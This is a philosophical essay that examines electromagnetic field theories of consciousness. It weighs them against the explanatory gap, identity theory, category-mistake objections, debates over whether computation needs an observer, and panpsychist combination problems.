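Many philosophers think this demand for a derivation is a mistake. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that even the identity of water with H2O can't be derived in this way. In their view, scientists accept that water is H2O because this gives a simpler and more powerful account than treating them as two things that always occur together. If water merely accompanied H2O, a law would have to link them, and the behaviour of H2O molecules would no longer directly explain what water does.

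*Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson, 2001) describes one of Block and Stalnaker's examples, "ghost heat", an imaginary non-physical substance that has the same effects as the motion of molecules. No fact about molecules rules it out, so Block and Stalnaker think scientists reject it because a world without it is simpler. If simplicity justifies identifying heat with molecular motion, it should also justify identifying an experience with the physical state that always accompanies it. Block and Stalnaker add that "Identities don't have explanations".

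Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, defends this last point perhaps most clearly. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask why he used two names, but it makes no sense to ask why he was himself. Papineau asks what a derivation could explain that an identity based on ordinary evidence could not. If experiments show that pain is the firing of C-fibres, scientists can already explain why injuries hurt and why people avoid what hurts them. Injuries make C-fibres fire, and the firing makes people pull away.

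Papineau thinks people feel a gap because they never fully believe the identity. They ask how the brain "generates" or "gives rise to" experience, as a fire gives rise to smoke, but H2O doesn't give rise to water. Another sign is that even materialists easily imagine a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no experience. They would find it absurd to imagine Cicero existing without Tully once they knew both names referred to one Roman. On this view, if the evidence showed that R is the experience of red, there would be nothing left to ask.

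Chalmers and Jackson reply that the facts settle whether water is H2O, even if nobody can define "water" precisely. They compare the case to knowledge. In one example, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Most people who hear this story can tell that Smith's belief is true but isn't knowledge, even though philosophers have failed for decades to agree on a definition of knowledge.

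In the same way, someone who understood the word "water" and had a complete description of the world could work out that water is H2O. The description would have to include where the person is, what things look and feel like to people, and a statement that nothing else exists, which would rule out ghost heat. The same is true even of Mark Twain, since anyone who knew that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and published it under the name "Mark Twain" could deduce that he was Twain.

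Chalmers and Jackson conclude that an identity between an experience and a physical state would be unlike any other, because nobody could derive it from more basic facts. It would have to be added to physics as a separate principle. Chalmers puts the complaint as "No identification without explanation". The added principle would match physical states with experiences, as a dualist's law does, but would treat each matched pair as one thing. This makes the world simpler than the dualist's but leaves just as much unexplained.

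Papineau seems right that nobody needs to explain why a thing is itself. But Chalmers and Jackson ask a slightly different question, which is how the physical facts could show that the thing is an experience. An explorer might see one mountain from the north and from the south and give it two names. Nobody needs to explain why the mountain is itself, but a map would show how one mountain has both faces. Nobody has a comparable account of how R and the experience of red could be the same thing.

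The identity could still be true, but Pockett would have to choose between two positions. If Papineau is right, she needn't explain the identity once the evidence for it is good enough, but she should give up the comparison with atoms as an account of how matter gets its features, because she would have no explanation of that kind. If Chalmers and Jackson are right, her theory would leave the hard problem unsolved.

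Part of Papineau's case for materialism is also of little use to Pockett, whose conscious fields don't directly cause behaviour. Papineau argues that experiences must be physical because they have physical effects, and physical effects always have physical causes. McFadden can make the same argument about the field.

### Whether the gap is in our concepts

One can accept that the gap is real without concluding that experience is more than physical. The philosopher Thomas Foerster describes the "phenomenal concepts strategy" as the claim that the gap arises from something special about our concepts of consciousness, not about consciousness itself. A phenomenal concept is one that people use to think of an experience by how it feels.

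Papineau once suggested that these concepts work a little like quotation marks. To think about seeing red, a person has or imagines the experience and thinks, in effect, "the experience: this one". She can do this without knowing anything about its causes or effects, or about the brain. She therefore can't work out from a physical description which state she is thinking of, even if it is a physical state. On this account, when Mary leaves her room, she learns a new way of thinking about something she already knew under another description.

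The account also offers a reason why the identity feels wrong. When someone considers the claim that seeing red is a certain pattern in the field, the words "seeing red" may call up an image of red, while the words "a certain pattern in the field" do not. They may infer that the second description leaves the experience out, which Papineau calls the "antipathetic fallacy". The inference fails because a description can refer to an experience without producing it.

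The philosopher Pär Sundström has questioned this diagnosis, arguing that the phrase "John's most salient current experience" doesn't bring red to mind, yet nobody objects to the idea that this experience is one of seeing red. Papineau suggests that people may secretly imagine red when they hear the phrase, but he admits that this needs testing. If he is wrong about the cause of the intuition, his account of phenomenal concepts could still explain why Mary can't work out what red looks like.

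*Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers 2006) presents a dilemma for the phenomenal concept strategy, which attributes the gap to some feature of human thinking. If we can imagine zombies who lack that feature, then the physical facts don't explain it, and a gap remains. If we can't, then zombies have it too. But zombies have no experiences to know about, so a feature they share with us can't explain how we know about ours. Defenders of the strategy can reply that physical facts explain how the concepts work, and that Chalmers judges the rest using the way of thinking whose reliability is in dispute. This reply is reasonable, but it won't persuade anyone who is more certain of having experiences than of any theory about concepts.

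Papineau's view also counts against Pockett's prediction that people will get used to the idea. Richard Rorty thought that a community brought up on materialism would see no puzzle about mind and brain. Papineau suspects that the puzzle comes from how human minds work and will survive even if everyone accepts the evidence, just as the ground feels motionless even to people who know the Earth is moving. If he is right, even a true field theory might never seem obvious. If the puzzle does fade, as Pockett predicts, it could be because people have understood something or only because they have stopped asking.

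### What the field adds to the identity

None of these defences depends on the field. Papineau's examples include pain as the firing of C-fibres and seeing red as activity in V4, a part of the visual cortex that processes colour. If identities need no explanation, the identity between seeing red and activity in V4 needs none either. If phenomenal concepts make a field pattern seem to leave out the experience, they do the same for a pattern of nerve activity. Kripke's and Levine's arguments are also equally strong against both kinds of identity.

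In a 2012 post on the blog Conscious Entities, a reviewer of Pockett's paper sees nothing in a field that resembles a feeling more than a neuron does. If experience has to be something physical, the reviewer argues, we might as well choose the neurons and use Occam's razor to remove the field. The reviewer thinks Pockett's theory is tempting because people distinguish the mind's practical work from the feelings that come with it, so it seems natural to assign the work to the neurons and the feelings to the electric "buzz" around them. A 2005 dialogue about McFadden's theory on the same blog includes the remark that replacing one physical process with another "makes no difference whatever".

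Occam's razor favours neurons over the field only because neurons already explain people's reports, and it couldn't outweigh good evidence for the field. Leaving the field out of a theory of consciousness doesn't make the world any simpler, because the brain's field exists whether or not it is conscious. Each theory also needs one identity that nobody can derive, between experience and either the field or neural activity. If every experiment favoured the field, a theorist who removed it would be discarding the best predictor of what people experience. But such evidence would show which physical state to identify with experience, without making the identity any easier to understand.

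Field theorists answer that experience is unified and the field is too. In the dialogue, McFadden's defender says that one field can combine the influence of all the senses. This is the right sort of answer, because if it worked, a feature of experience would follow from the field and not from the neurons, and the argument would no longer work equally well with either. But the other speaker objects that a single field would blend everything together, and fields do add up unless neurons sort out what belongs with what. Even a successful argument from unity would not explain why there is any experience.

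Pockett gives a different answer in *Midwifing a Science of Consciousness* (2022). She reports that a cellular neurophysiologist asked her what was wrong with saying "consciousness is the brain" and stopping there. She replies that the neural identity theory predicts that experiences always go with the firing of particular neurons or groups of neurons, and that experiments have contradicted this often enough to make the theory unacceptable. She also rejects the view that consciousness is a process and not a thing, because she thinks it makes consciousness abstract, which leaves the field as her remaining candidate.

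Her argument would work only if she had considered every serious alternative. Evidence against a link between experience and neuronal firing doesn't count against theories based on synaptic currents. Even ruling out every rival would only give a reason to believe the identity, not explain it, just as a detective who rules out every other suspect may still not know the motive.

Identifying experience with a field may have one advantage over identifying it with the activity of neurons. Levine allows that some facts have no explanation. Physicists can measure the gravitational constant, for example, but can't derive it from anything deeper. He finds it odd, though, that an unexplained fact should first appear in something as complicated as a brain. The electromagnetic field is one of the basic things in physics, so if nature contains an unexplained link between the physical world and experience,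 the field looks like a better place for it than a neuron.

But Pockett identifies experience with field patterns that depend on the layers of the cortex, not with a basic property of the field. A law of nature that applied only to such patterns would be as strange as one that applied only to neurons. To use the advantage, a field theorist would have to link experience to some simple property that fields have everywhere, which would probably mean accepting that experience occurs far outside the brain.

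## Whether the identity, or the question, is a category error

Some philosophers think no evidence could support the claim that "seeing red is a pattern in an electromagnetic field," because it puts experience in the wrong category. Some defenders of field theories instead accuse people who doubt the identity of being confused. The charge of a "category mistake" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who introduced the term in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

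Ryle imagined a foreigner who tours the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices of Oxford or Cambridge and then asks where the University is. He takes the University for another institution that his hosts have not yet shown him, but it is just the way in which everything he has seen is organized.

Ryle was attacking dualism. He thought Descartes had treated the mind as an extra thing hidden behind a person's behaviour, much as the visitor treats the University as an extra building. But Ryle did not conclude that the mind is the brain, because he thought materialists also start from a bad question. They accept that "mind" and "matter" name rival things of the same sort, then try to reduce one to the other. Both sides of the present argument can therefore cite him.

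### Fields have strengths and places

Suppose that while a volunteer sees red, the field in her visual cortex has a strength of 1 mV/mm and points towards the surface. Identical things share all their properties, so if her experience is that field, it also has a strength of 1 mV/mm, points towards the surface and sits just inside the back of her skull. That sounds absurd, not merely false, so a critic can conclude that the experience is not the field.

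In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) answers the same objection to identifying experiences with brain processes. The objection is that an after-image, such as the coloured patch people see after looking at a bright light, isn't in physical space, whereas a brain process is. Smart replies that he is identifying the brain process with the experience of having the after-image, not with the after-image itself. As with Place's green after-image, nothing in the brain needs to have the colour, because the experience of seeing orange isn't orange.

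Another version of the objection is that a movement in the brain can be straight or circular, but it makes no sense to say this of seeing yellow. Smart replies that two expressions can refer to the same thing even if people use them differently. For example, someone who says "somebody telephoned" may be reporting a call from the doctor without knowing it.

Smart's main example is lightning, which Place had also used. A flash of lightning is a single thing, which physicists describe as an electrical discharge. Nobody in 1600 would have understood the claim that a flash carries 30,000 amperes, but such measurements are now ordinary. Smart thinks people could adopt a similar convention for describing experiences in physical terms.

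A good reply to the charge that it is nonsense to identify an experience with an electromagnetic field is that people could start describing experiences in units of field strength, as they came to describe lightning in amperes. Some physical descriptions already fit experiences, which can begin at noon and last two seconds. But a convention alone proves little, since people could also agree to say that the number seven is in Paris. Describing lightning in amperes was worthwhile because it helps explain thunder. The current heats the air so quickly that the air expands in a shock wave, which people hear. Giving an experience a strength in mV/mm would be worthwhile if it explained, say, how vivid a red looks.

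The lightning example also leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Smart says that by "lightning" he means the flash that anyone can observe, not how it looks to someone. He takes the look to be a brain state that the lightning causes in the observer. Physicists could therefore identify lightning with a discharge without explaining its look. A field theorist who identifies the look itself with a field can't leave it unexplained.

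Smart felt least confident that he had met the objection that experiences might have irreducibly mental properties even if they are brain processes. His answer, the topic-neutral analysis, works only if people can tell that two experiences are alike without being able to say in what respect, and he wasn't sure they can.

### Persons see, and their parts don't

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made a different objection in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). In their view, people and other animals see, think and feel pain, and it makes no sense to say that a brain or any part of one does. They call this error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They would presumably find it as confused to say that an electromagnetic field sees red as to say that a neuron does.

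If Bennett and Hacker are right, one of the main arguments for field theories is weaker. McFadden asks who sees the impossible triangle when each member of a network knows only a few handshakes. Poom similarly objects that no individual neuron has access to the state of the whole system. Bennett and Hacker could answer that, in the case of a brain, the person looking at the drawing sees the triangle, and no neuron has to see it, just as no muscle has to go for a walk when a person does.

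The comparison with walking also suggests how to defend the identity. A walk consists of movements of a person's legs, although the person, not her legs, goes for the walk. Similarly, the volunteer's seeing red might be an event in her brain's electromagnetic field. A field theorist can say this without claiming that the field sees anything.

Pockett can't rely on this defence alone. She accepts that the right pattern would be an experience even if a device produced it outside any brain, so there could be an experience of red with no person to have it. She could say that the pattern itself is the subject, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say of their closed pockets of field. Bennett and Hacker would reply that she has stopped using "experience" in its ordinary sense. That may be true, but scientists often stretch words usefully. Physicists speak of the temperature at the centre of the Sun, for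 example, which nobody will ever feel. But physicists can say what the Sun's temperature has in common with a warm bath's, while Pockett can't yet say what makes the device's field an experience.

### One thing under two descriptions

Poom suggests that people who think consciousness can't be physical may be making a category mistake, like someone who asks where in the brain the experience of red is. This example fits his own theory badly. If the experience is a pattern in the brain's field, it is located where the pattern is, and Poom himself links the contents of experience to localized patterns. Smart's distinction between a red patch and the experience of seeing one is more useful here, because only searching the brain for the patch is a mistake.

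Poom holds that an experience and the physical state behind it are one entity under two descriptions, a "within view" and an "outside view". He adds that rejecting this identity brings back dualism. But someone can reject the identity between experience and a field without being a dualist, because she may think experience is neural activity, or a function that many kinds of physical system could perform. Poom also calls field theories "soft dualism", because they divide the brain into neurons that work without experience and a field that has it. Both parts are physical, unlike in Descartes's dualism, so calling a view dualist does little to settle whether it is right.

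Smart thought dualism was intelligible, and that no experiment could decide between his view and the view that experiences are non-physical by-products of the brain. He compared the second view to the naturalist Philip Gosse's claim that God created the Earth about 6,000 years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse, but anyone who agrees with him has to accept millions of facts about fossils without explanation. Smart rejected dualism because it likewise requires many unexplained laws linking brain states to experiences. This is a reason for identifying experiences with something physical, but it doesn't favour fields over neurons.

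Poom's inside and outside descriptions don't remove the hard problem either. Most people assume that the field around a power line has only an outside description. If experience is how the brain's field feels from the inside, one can still ask why that field has an inside view and the power line's doesn't. Poom answers that only certain coherent patterns can sustain experience, but this doesn't explain why those patterns have an inside view.

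The hard problem seems unlike the visitor's question about the University. The visitor has nothing left to ask once his hosts explain that the colleges and departments together teach students and award degrees. Someone who has studied every measurement of a field can still ask about the experience, because nobody can give her the explanation that would end her questions. Smart used a similar example, in which nations are nothing over and above their citizens, but he warned that sensations and brain processes are not related in quite this way. Nations necessarily consist of citizens, whereas scientists had to discover that the brain has anything to do with sensations.

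Ryle's example would be awkward for Poom even if it fit. A university can replace all its buildings and members and remain the same university, provided its organization survives. If experience were like that, it would depend on how the brain is organized rather than what it is made of. That is close to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, which Poom rejects.

Poom compares the hard problem to asking what space, time or the electromagnetic field is in itself, and says that the ambition to solve it may be unrealistically high. He doesn't in the end call it a mistake, and a question that is too hard to answer still makes sense. He would rather work on Seth's "real problem", by matching features of experience to features of the brain and its field. This is a reasonable research plan, since physicists measured electric fields very precisely without settling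 what they are in themselves. But it sets the hard problem aside, which someone who studies neurons can do just as easily.

### Explaining what is subjective

Poom also draws on *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021), whose conclusions are less modest than his. In it, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues criticize the assumption that science can and should explain only objective properties. They agree that an explanation must be objective, but say that what it explains need not be. They insist that science must account for how an experience feels, which is subjective, because otherwise the feeling would be magic.

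Ellia and colleagues use the example of someone looking at a large dark screen. She might report only that she sees "a vast, empty canvas", but her experience has much more structure than her report conveys. Every spot on the canvas overlaps other spots, contains smaller ones and lies inside larger ones. Neighbouring spots also join to make bigger ones. Ellia and colleagues think these relations make the canvas feel like space rather than, say, the smell of vanilla.

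Integrated information theory identifies an experience with a "cause–effect structure", meaning all the ways in which a system in its present state can affect itself. A grid of neurons with sideways connections between neighbours has a structure whose overlaps and inclusions match those of experienced space, and a randomly connected network doesn't. In simulations, networks with and without the sideways connections fixed on a target equally well, but only those with the connections had the right structure, so on this theory only they could experience space.

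Ellia and colleagues give a more specific account of why space feels as it does than any field theorist has given. They show how the structure of neural connections could match the structure of felt space. But their account also starts from an identity that nobody can derive, between experience and cause–effect structure, and it doesn't explain why a cause–effect structure should feel like anything.

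Their theory predicts that altering the connections in a visual area would warp experienced space even if the neurons' activity stayed the same. A field theorist should expect no change in the experience, because if the currents stayed the same, the slow field would too. A volunteer could report the warping only if activity changed somewhere, so researchers would have to hold it constant in the visual area and let it vary in later brain areas. Poom mentions studies in which adaptation altered both neural connections and perceived distances, but the neurons' activity presumably changed as well.

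### Does computation need an observer?

Poom prefers fields mainly because he thinks a field exists in itself, while patterns of computation and causal organization exist "only from an external observer's perspective". He draws partly on Lerchner (2026), who argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation can't produce consciousness because nothing counts as computation until a conscious being interprets it.

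Suppose a device steps through 1, 2 and 3 volts. If 1 volt stands for the note C, 2 for D and 3 for E, the device has played C, D, E. If 1 volt stands for E and 3 for C, it has played the same tune backwards. The voltages could also stand for share prices. Electrical laws determine which voltage comes next, but nothing in the device determines what the voltages mean. Lerchner calls the person who assigns the meanings a "mapmaker". He concludes that the mapmaker must already be conscious, so people who expect computation to produce consciousness have the order wrong, which he too calls a category error.

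Philosophers have argued for decades about what determines which procedure a physical system carries out. Campero and colleagues describe Hilary Putnam and John Searle as holding that it depends on the observer, while David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini think facts about causes and mechanisms can settle it.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, concede that labels depend on an observer but deny that causal organization does. If raising the device's second voltage makes its third voltage fall, that is true whatever notes or prices the voltages stand for. In a device that plays back a recording, changing the second voltage would not affect the third. The two devices could produce the same sequence and still be organized differently, and an experimenter could discover this by changing the second voltage in each.

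Researchers still have to choose where a system ends, which variables to measure and how finely to measure them. Ma and Kanai reply that these choices differ from labels, because someone who divides a system in the wrong places will predict effects that don't occur, whereas renaming a voltage changes no prediction.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner against replies of this kind. They argue that if two different physical systems carry out the same computation, the computation can't be identical to either of them. They conclude that it must be an abstract type, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. But two stones can each weigh a kilogram before anybody weighs them, so a type can be abstract without depending on an observer. The argument would also count against field theories, because a field pattern that fifty volunteers shared when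 they saw red would be a type too.

Ma and Kanai seem to have the stronger argument here, although they defend less than a functionalist needs. They set the hard problem aside and argue only that causal organization is objective enough to be a candidate for consciousness, but it could be objective and still have nothing to do with experience.

Even if Lerchner is right, his argument doesn't favour fields over neurons. He objects to treating a description as the thing it describes, and a living neuron is not a description. Poom points out that simulating the weather produces no rain, and the same is true of simulating a neuron or a field. Bishop and Nasuto accept Lerchner's argument and conclude that consciousness depends on metabolism, because a living body has a stake in its own survival. To get from Lerchner's argument to fields, Poom needs his stronger claim that causal organization also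 exists only for an observer. Lerchner's example doesn't support that claim, because the laws of electricity govern how one voltage leads to the next, whatever anyone takes the voltages to mean.

Fields themselves are hard to describe without causal organization. Physicists define the electric field at a point by the force it would exert on a charge placed there:

$$\mathbf{E} = \frac{\mathbf{F}}{q}$$

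Here **E** is the field, **F** is the force in newtons on a small stationary charge, and *q* is the size of the charge in coulombs. The definition describes what would happen if a charge were present, and Ma and Kanai use facts of this kind to identify a system's organization.

### Does a field pattern need one too?

The strength of a field at a point doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. But field theorists identify experience with patterns, and to pick out a pattern, a researcher has to choose a region, a spatial scale, a stretch of time and usually a band of frequencies. Poom associates the contents of experience with changes in the strength of fast rhythms. Suppose a recording at one place in the cortex has this form, where *t* is the time in seconds:

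$$\cos(2\pi\cdot 40t)\,\cos(2\pi\cdot 5t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi\cdot 35t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi\cdot 45t)$$

Two gamma rhythms of equal, constant strength, at 35 and 45 cycles per second, add up to a single rhythm of 40 cycles per second that swells and fades ten times a second. Both descriptions are of the same field. If experience depends on the swelling, a field theorist has to explain why the single-rhythm description is the right one.

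This problem is milder than the one with the tune, because both descriptions make the same predictions and anyone can convert one into the other. How neurons respond could also give us a reason to prefer one description. If a cell fires whenever the rhythm swells, then the swelling has an effect in the brain. But that would be choosing the pattern by its effects on neurons, which is causal organization again.

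Lerchner's argument would count against some field theorists if it worked. He says it applies to analogue devices as well as digital ones, since the hands of a clock tell the time only to someone who reads them. Poom thinks the brain's field carries out "field computation" by adding waves. Lerchner's reasoning implies that this computation would also need a mapmaker. Poom could drop the word "computation" and say that the physical field is what matters, but he would still have to say which of its features matter.

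A field theorist could avoid needing an observer to pick out a pattern by identifying an experience with the exact field, meaning its value at every point in the brain at every moment. But the exact field never repeats, so two people seeing red would never have the same field, and one person would never have the same field twice. The theory also couldn't separate the field of the visual cortex from that of the cerebellum, or the part of the field that is the experience from the rest.

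The topological features that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for would be a better solution, if brains have them, because they wouldn't depend on a researcher's choice of threshold. Without such features, field theorists will probably have to identify the conscious pattern by its effects on neurons, as McFadden already does. If they do, they can't dismiss theories about neurons by arguing that causal organization exists only for an observer.

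## Theories that give the field an inner side

Maxwell's equations contain no term for experience. Several field theorists accept that better measurements of the field won't fill this gap, so they add a principle of their own, usually that fields, or matter in general, have an inner side, experience, that physics leaves out. Many of these theories are versions of panpsychism, the view that some form of experience is a basic feature of matter or fields.

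### If every correlate is already a field

Hales and Ericson try to get as far as they can with standard physics. In *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, they argue that every proposed correlate of consciousness, whether neural, computational or quantum, describes what electromagnetic fields are doing. Like Barrett, they set aside gravity and the nuclear forces, which leaves electromagnetism. It joins atoms into molecules, drives ions through channels, and is involved in every method of studying the brain, from EEG to surgery. They conclude that nothing else in the brain could be responsible for experience.

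This goes a little too far, because although electromagnetic forces hold an electron in an atom, the electron is a particle of matter, not a piece of the electromagnetic field. Even if the conclusion were true, it would settle very little. Hales and Ericson compare differently organized fields to two walls made of the same bricks. Explaining why one wall stands and the other falls requires looking at how the bricks are arranged, and theories about neurons describe an arrangement.

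Hales and Ericson admit that the explanatory gap remains. Physics has no account of what it is like to be an electromagnetic field, so they write that fields "formally fail to explain" consciousness, as every other correlate does. They think present physics describes only how the world appears to a scientific observer, and they want a second kind of description that covers what the world is made of beneath those appearances.

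To find the principle behind experience, physicists would simulate networks of simple elements, such as strings or cells that update by fixed rules, until one network produced electromagnetic fields. Comparing the description of the network with that of the fields might then reveal the principle. The researchers who propose this write, "We authors do not know what this principle is."

### Russell on what physics describes

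The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes the structure of the world but not its inner nature. Physicists identify electric charge by how charged things attract and repel one another, and mass by how strongly an object resists acceleration. Similarly, someone who learned chess from a rule book would know how a bishop moves, but not whether it was made of wood or ivory. If Russell was right, Hales and Ericson's underlying network could not reveal this inner nature either, because a description of the network would specify only how its elements affect one another.

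Russell thought experience was the one exception, because people know their own experiences directly, without inferring them from instrument readings. An experience might therefore be the inner nature of a brain event that physics describes by its structure and effects.

Jones extends this kind of view to everything. In his section of the review by Jones and Hunt, he proposes that consciousness is the hidden nature of all matter and energy, that it occupies space and exerts forces, and that nothing else exists. He points out that people know the outside world only indirectly, through reflected light, sense organs and instruments, so its real nature could be experience for all anyone knows.

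Theories that give the field an inner side offer a good explanation of why a researcher who records a volunteer's brain never finds the red that the volunteer sees. The instruments register the field's effects on them, whereas the red is what the field, or the matter producing it, is in itself. These theories also give experience a causal role, because if experience is what has the charge, it exerts the forces that physicists measure.

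But "for all anyone knows" only establishes a possibility. The inner nature of matter could be something nobody has experienced or imagined. The quality of an experience also makes no difference to the physics. Suppose the inner nature of one person's brain activity is red and another's is green, but the same forces act in the same way in both brains. Both people will say they see red. Jones also accepts that his view makes even atoms conscious.

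### Why the electromagnetic field?

Russell's point applies to gravity and to the particles in an atomic nucleus as much as to electromagnetism. Field theorists therefore need a separate reason to single out the electromagnetic field.

Keppler (2021), in *Building Blocks for the Development of a Self-Consistent Electromagnetic Field Theory*, argues that electromagnetism is by far the dominant force at the scale of living things, and Hunt makes the same argument. This dominance explains why brains evolved to work electrically, but it doesn't show that electromagnetism has an inner side and gravity lacks one.

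Most theorists who give the electromagnetic field an inner side don't claim that it alone has one. Jones thinks everything consists of consciousness, and Hunt's theory allows for experience in any kind of matter or field. If so, the proteins and ions in a neuron have an inner side too, and the principle gives no reason to favor the field around them. Saying that fields are more basic than matter doesn't help, because in modern physics electrons are themselves vibrations of a field, the electron field, which belongs to the neuron as much as to anything else.

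A panpsychist might still favour the electromagnetic field because it extends continuously between cells and so could unite what they contain. If that argument fails, the panpsychist has no obvious reason to prefer the field to the neurons.

### McFadden's view from the inside

Chalmers suggested in 1995 that information has two aspects, one physical and one experienced. McFadden builds on this by proposing that awareness is what complex information in an electromagnetic field feels like from the inside. Suppose the field in someone's brain carries the information that a sound has a frequency of about 256 cycles per second. An outside observer can detect this information, and from the inside it is the experience of hearing middle C.

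McFadden distinguishes three levels of awareness by how much information they can hold and whether they can report it. An electron or atom is aware only of the limited information it carries, whether or not it is in a brain. A field can hold all the information in a face or word, and so can be aware of all of it. The third level, consciousness, is field awareness that can also influence speech or other actions.

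McFadden says that moving from one level to the next requires no new principle, so his theory has to assume experience at the lowest level, as a property of all information. The field explains how awareness could become complex, and its influence on neurons explains how people can talk about awareness, but neither explains why there is any awareness. McFadden also applies the assumption about information inconsistently, since he calls it meaningless to ask whether radio and television signals are aware, although they carry information.

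McFadden's comparison with soup is also a problem for his own theory, because at any single point an electromagnetic field has only a strength and a direction, and these could be the same in a brain and in soup. To say that a field is aware of a whole face, he has to treat the field as one thing and a group of particles as many, which repeats his argument from unity.

McFadden has another reason for thinking that fields carry information. A signal travels along a wire at nearly the speed of light, while the electrons drift at about a millimetre per second, so the electrons can't be carrying it. In a nerve, the ions cross the membrane at right angles to the direction of the signal. He concludes that the electromagnetic field is the only conceivable carrier of the information.

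A pattern can travel much further than the things that make it up. When a row of dominoes falls, each domino stays roughly where it is while the wave moves along the row, and the dominoes are the wave's only carrier. Similarly, a nerve signal involves a moving change in voltage, which ions crossing the membrane renew at each stage.

### Two frames of reference

McFadden takes his model for the two aspects from relativity, in which observers moving relative to each other can measure different electric and magnetic fields in the same place. He suggests that information and awareness are likewise one thing seen from different frames of reference. For electric fields, at speeds far below that of light, the rule connecting two observers is

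$$\mathbf{E}' = \mathbf{E} + \mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{B}$$

Here **E** and **B** are the electric and magnetic fields that a stationary observer measures. A second observer, moving at velocity **v**, measures the electric field **E**′. The symbol × marks a product that depends only on motion across the magnetic field. Someone standing beside a magnet measures no electric field. Someone moving at right angles to the magnet's field at 10 metres per second, where the field is 0.5 tesla, measures an electric field of 5 volts per metre. Each person can calculate what the other will measure.

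Nobody has a rule like this relating information to awareness. Even with a complete record of the field in someone's brain, a researcher could not calculate how middle C sounds to that person.

The physical idea of a frame of reference doesn't apply here either. A frame depends on how an observer is moving, so a researcher sitting still beside a volunteer is in the same frame as her brain, yet doesn't hear what she hears. McFadden must mean something else by "inside", and he doesn't say what it is.

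### How small minds could form a large one

If atoms or neurons have experiences of their own, something has to combine those experiences into the experience of a person. Philosophers now call this the combination problem. The philosopher and psychologist William James described it in 1890. He wrote that however close together a hundred feelings are, each remains "shut in its own skin", and that a consciousness of the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling, which nobody could deduce from the others.

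In *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, Hunt and Schooler (2019) propose general resonance theory. They assume that everything vibrates and has at least a little experience. Things vibrating near one another often fall into a shared rhythm, as fireflies do when they flash together. Hunt and Schooler conjecture that a shared rhythm also joins small minds into a larger one, because it lets the parts exchange energy and information much faster. The particles in a boulder don't share information this way, so any minds in it remain tiny and separate.

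Only the second axiom brings in experience, and Hunt and Schooler say that it is their starting point. They find it more plausible that mind gradually became richer, as life did, than that it suddenly appeared in matter that had none. But the comparison with life is awkward, because life developed gradually from chemistry, yet few people would conclude that atoms are slightly alive. A panpsychist can reply, as Chalmers does about vitalism, that life consists of functions and experience doesn't, but then the argument depends on the hard problem and evolution adds nothing to it.

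The resonance is meant to solve the combination problem, which is how small minds could combine into a larger one. James held that each feeling is closed off from the others, and Hunt and Schooler say that synchrony connects them. They add that the smaller minds survive inside the larger one, quoting the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead: "the many become one and are increased by one".

Open windows would let the small minds affect one another, but people also affect one another and remain separate. Whitehead's phrase describes the arrival of James's extra feeling without explaining it. If that feeling is new, panpsychists face a version of the problem they hoped to avoid, because a person's mind still appears where there was no such mind before.

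Hunt and Schooler's examples of synchrony include the Moon, which turns once on its axis for each orbit of the Earth. They can deny that the Earth and Moon share a mind, because combining into one mind also requires a jump in information flow. But nerve fibres also carry information, so this requirement doesn't favour fields.

Their figures don't give a definite size for the combined mind either. They say the distance a signal covers in one cycle limits how large a mind can be. They put this distance at 9 millimetres for beta waves, at 25 cycles per second, and 60 centimetres, several times the length of a brain, for theta waves, at 5 cycles per second. Without a rule for choosing between the waves, the theory could describe a person as one mind or many.

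Hunt and Schooler point out that materialists must also explain how the parts of a brain produce one mind, but the tasks differ. Materialists have to show how unconscious processes work together, and people understand many cases of parts working together, such as an engine. But nobody has a clear example of several subjects becoming one, which is what panpsychists have to explain.

### Whether a continuous field avoids the problem

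A continuous field might seem to avoid the combination problem because it has no separate pieces to combine. Hunt now writes that "fields are inherently unified", and Jones thinks the field along active circuits pools the separate consciousnesses of individual neurons. Hales and Ericson appeal to the way fields add together.

A continuous field still has parts. Anyone who attributes experience to each small region has to explain how those experiences combine, and there are far more possible regions than neurons. Treating the whole field as one subject avoids this problem but makes the boundary problem much harder, because the electromagnetic field extends through the whole universe.

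Adding the contributions to a field creates another problem, because many different sets of contributions give the same total. If only the total exists, it doesn't preserve the smaller minds that Hunt and Schooler say survive. If the contributions exist too, the total can be divided in endless ways, most of which don't correspond to minds that anyone wants to recognize. A theory could single out the division that matches the neurons that produced the contributions, but then the neurons, rather than the field, would determine which minds exist.

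The qualities of experience have to combine as well as the subjects. Drawing on resonance theory, Jones and Hunt answer that the qualities of a large mind are the sum of those of its parts, much as a chord is the sum of its notes or a mixed paint the sum of its colours. But in both examples the qualities combine in a single mind that already exists, that of the person who hears the notes together or sees the paint.

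### Keppler's sea of possible experience

Keppler works in the opposite direction, from one large field to individual minds. He expects brain tissue to resonate with the zero-point field, which is the electromagnetic field in its lowest-energy state, when it contains no light or other radiation but still fluctuates. It consists of many modes, which are patterns of vibration that each have their own frequency, and each mode has an energy of

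$$E_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}hf$$

where *f* is the frequency in cycles per second and *h* is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

Keppler postulates that this field has both a physical and an experiential aspect, and that each of its modes has its own elementary shade of experience. When the field is left alone, its modes are unrelated to one another, so these shades exist only as possibilities. A brain makes some of them actual by resonating with certain modes and locking them together. Keppler compares the modes to a keyboard that the brain plays.

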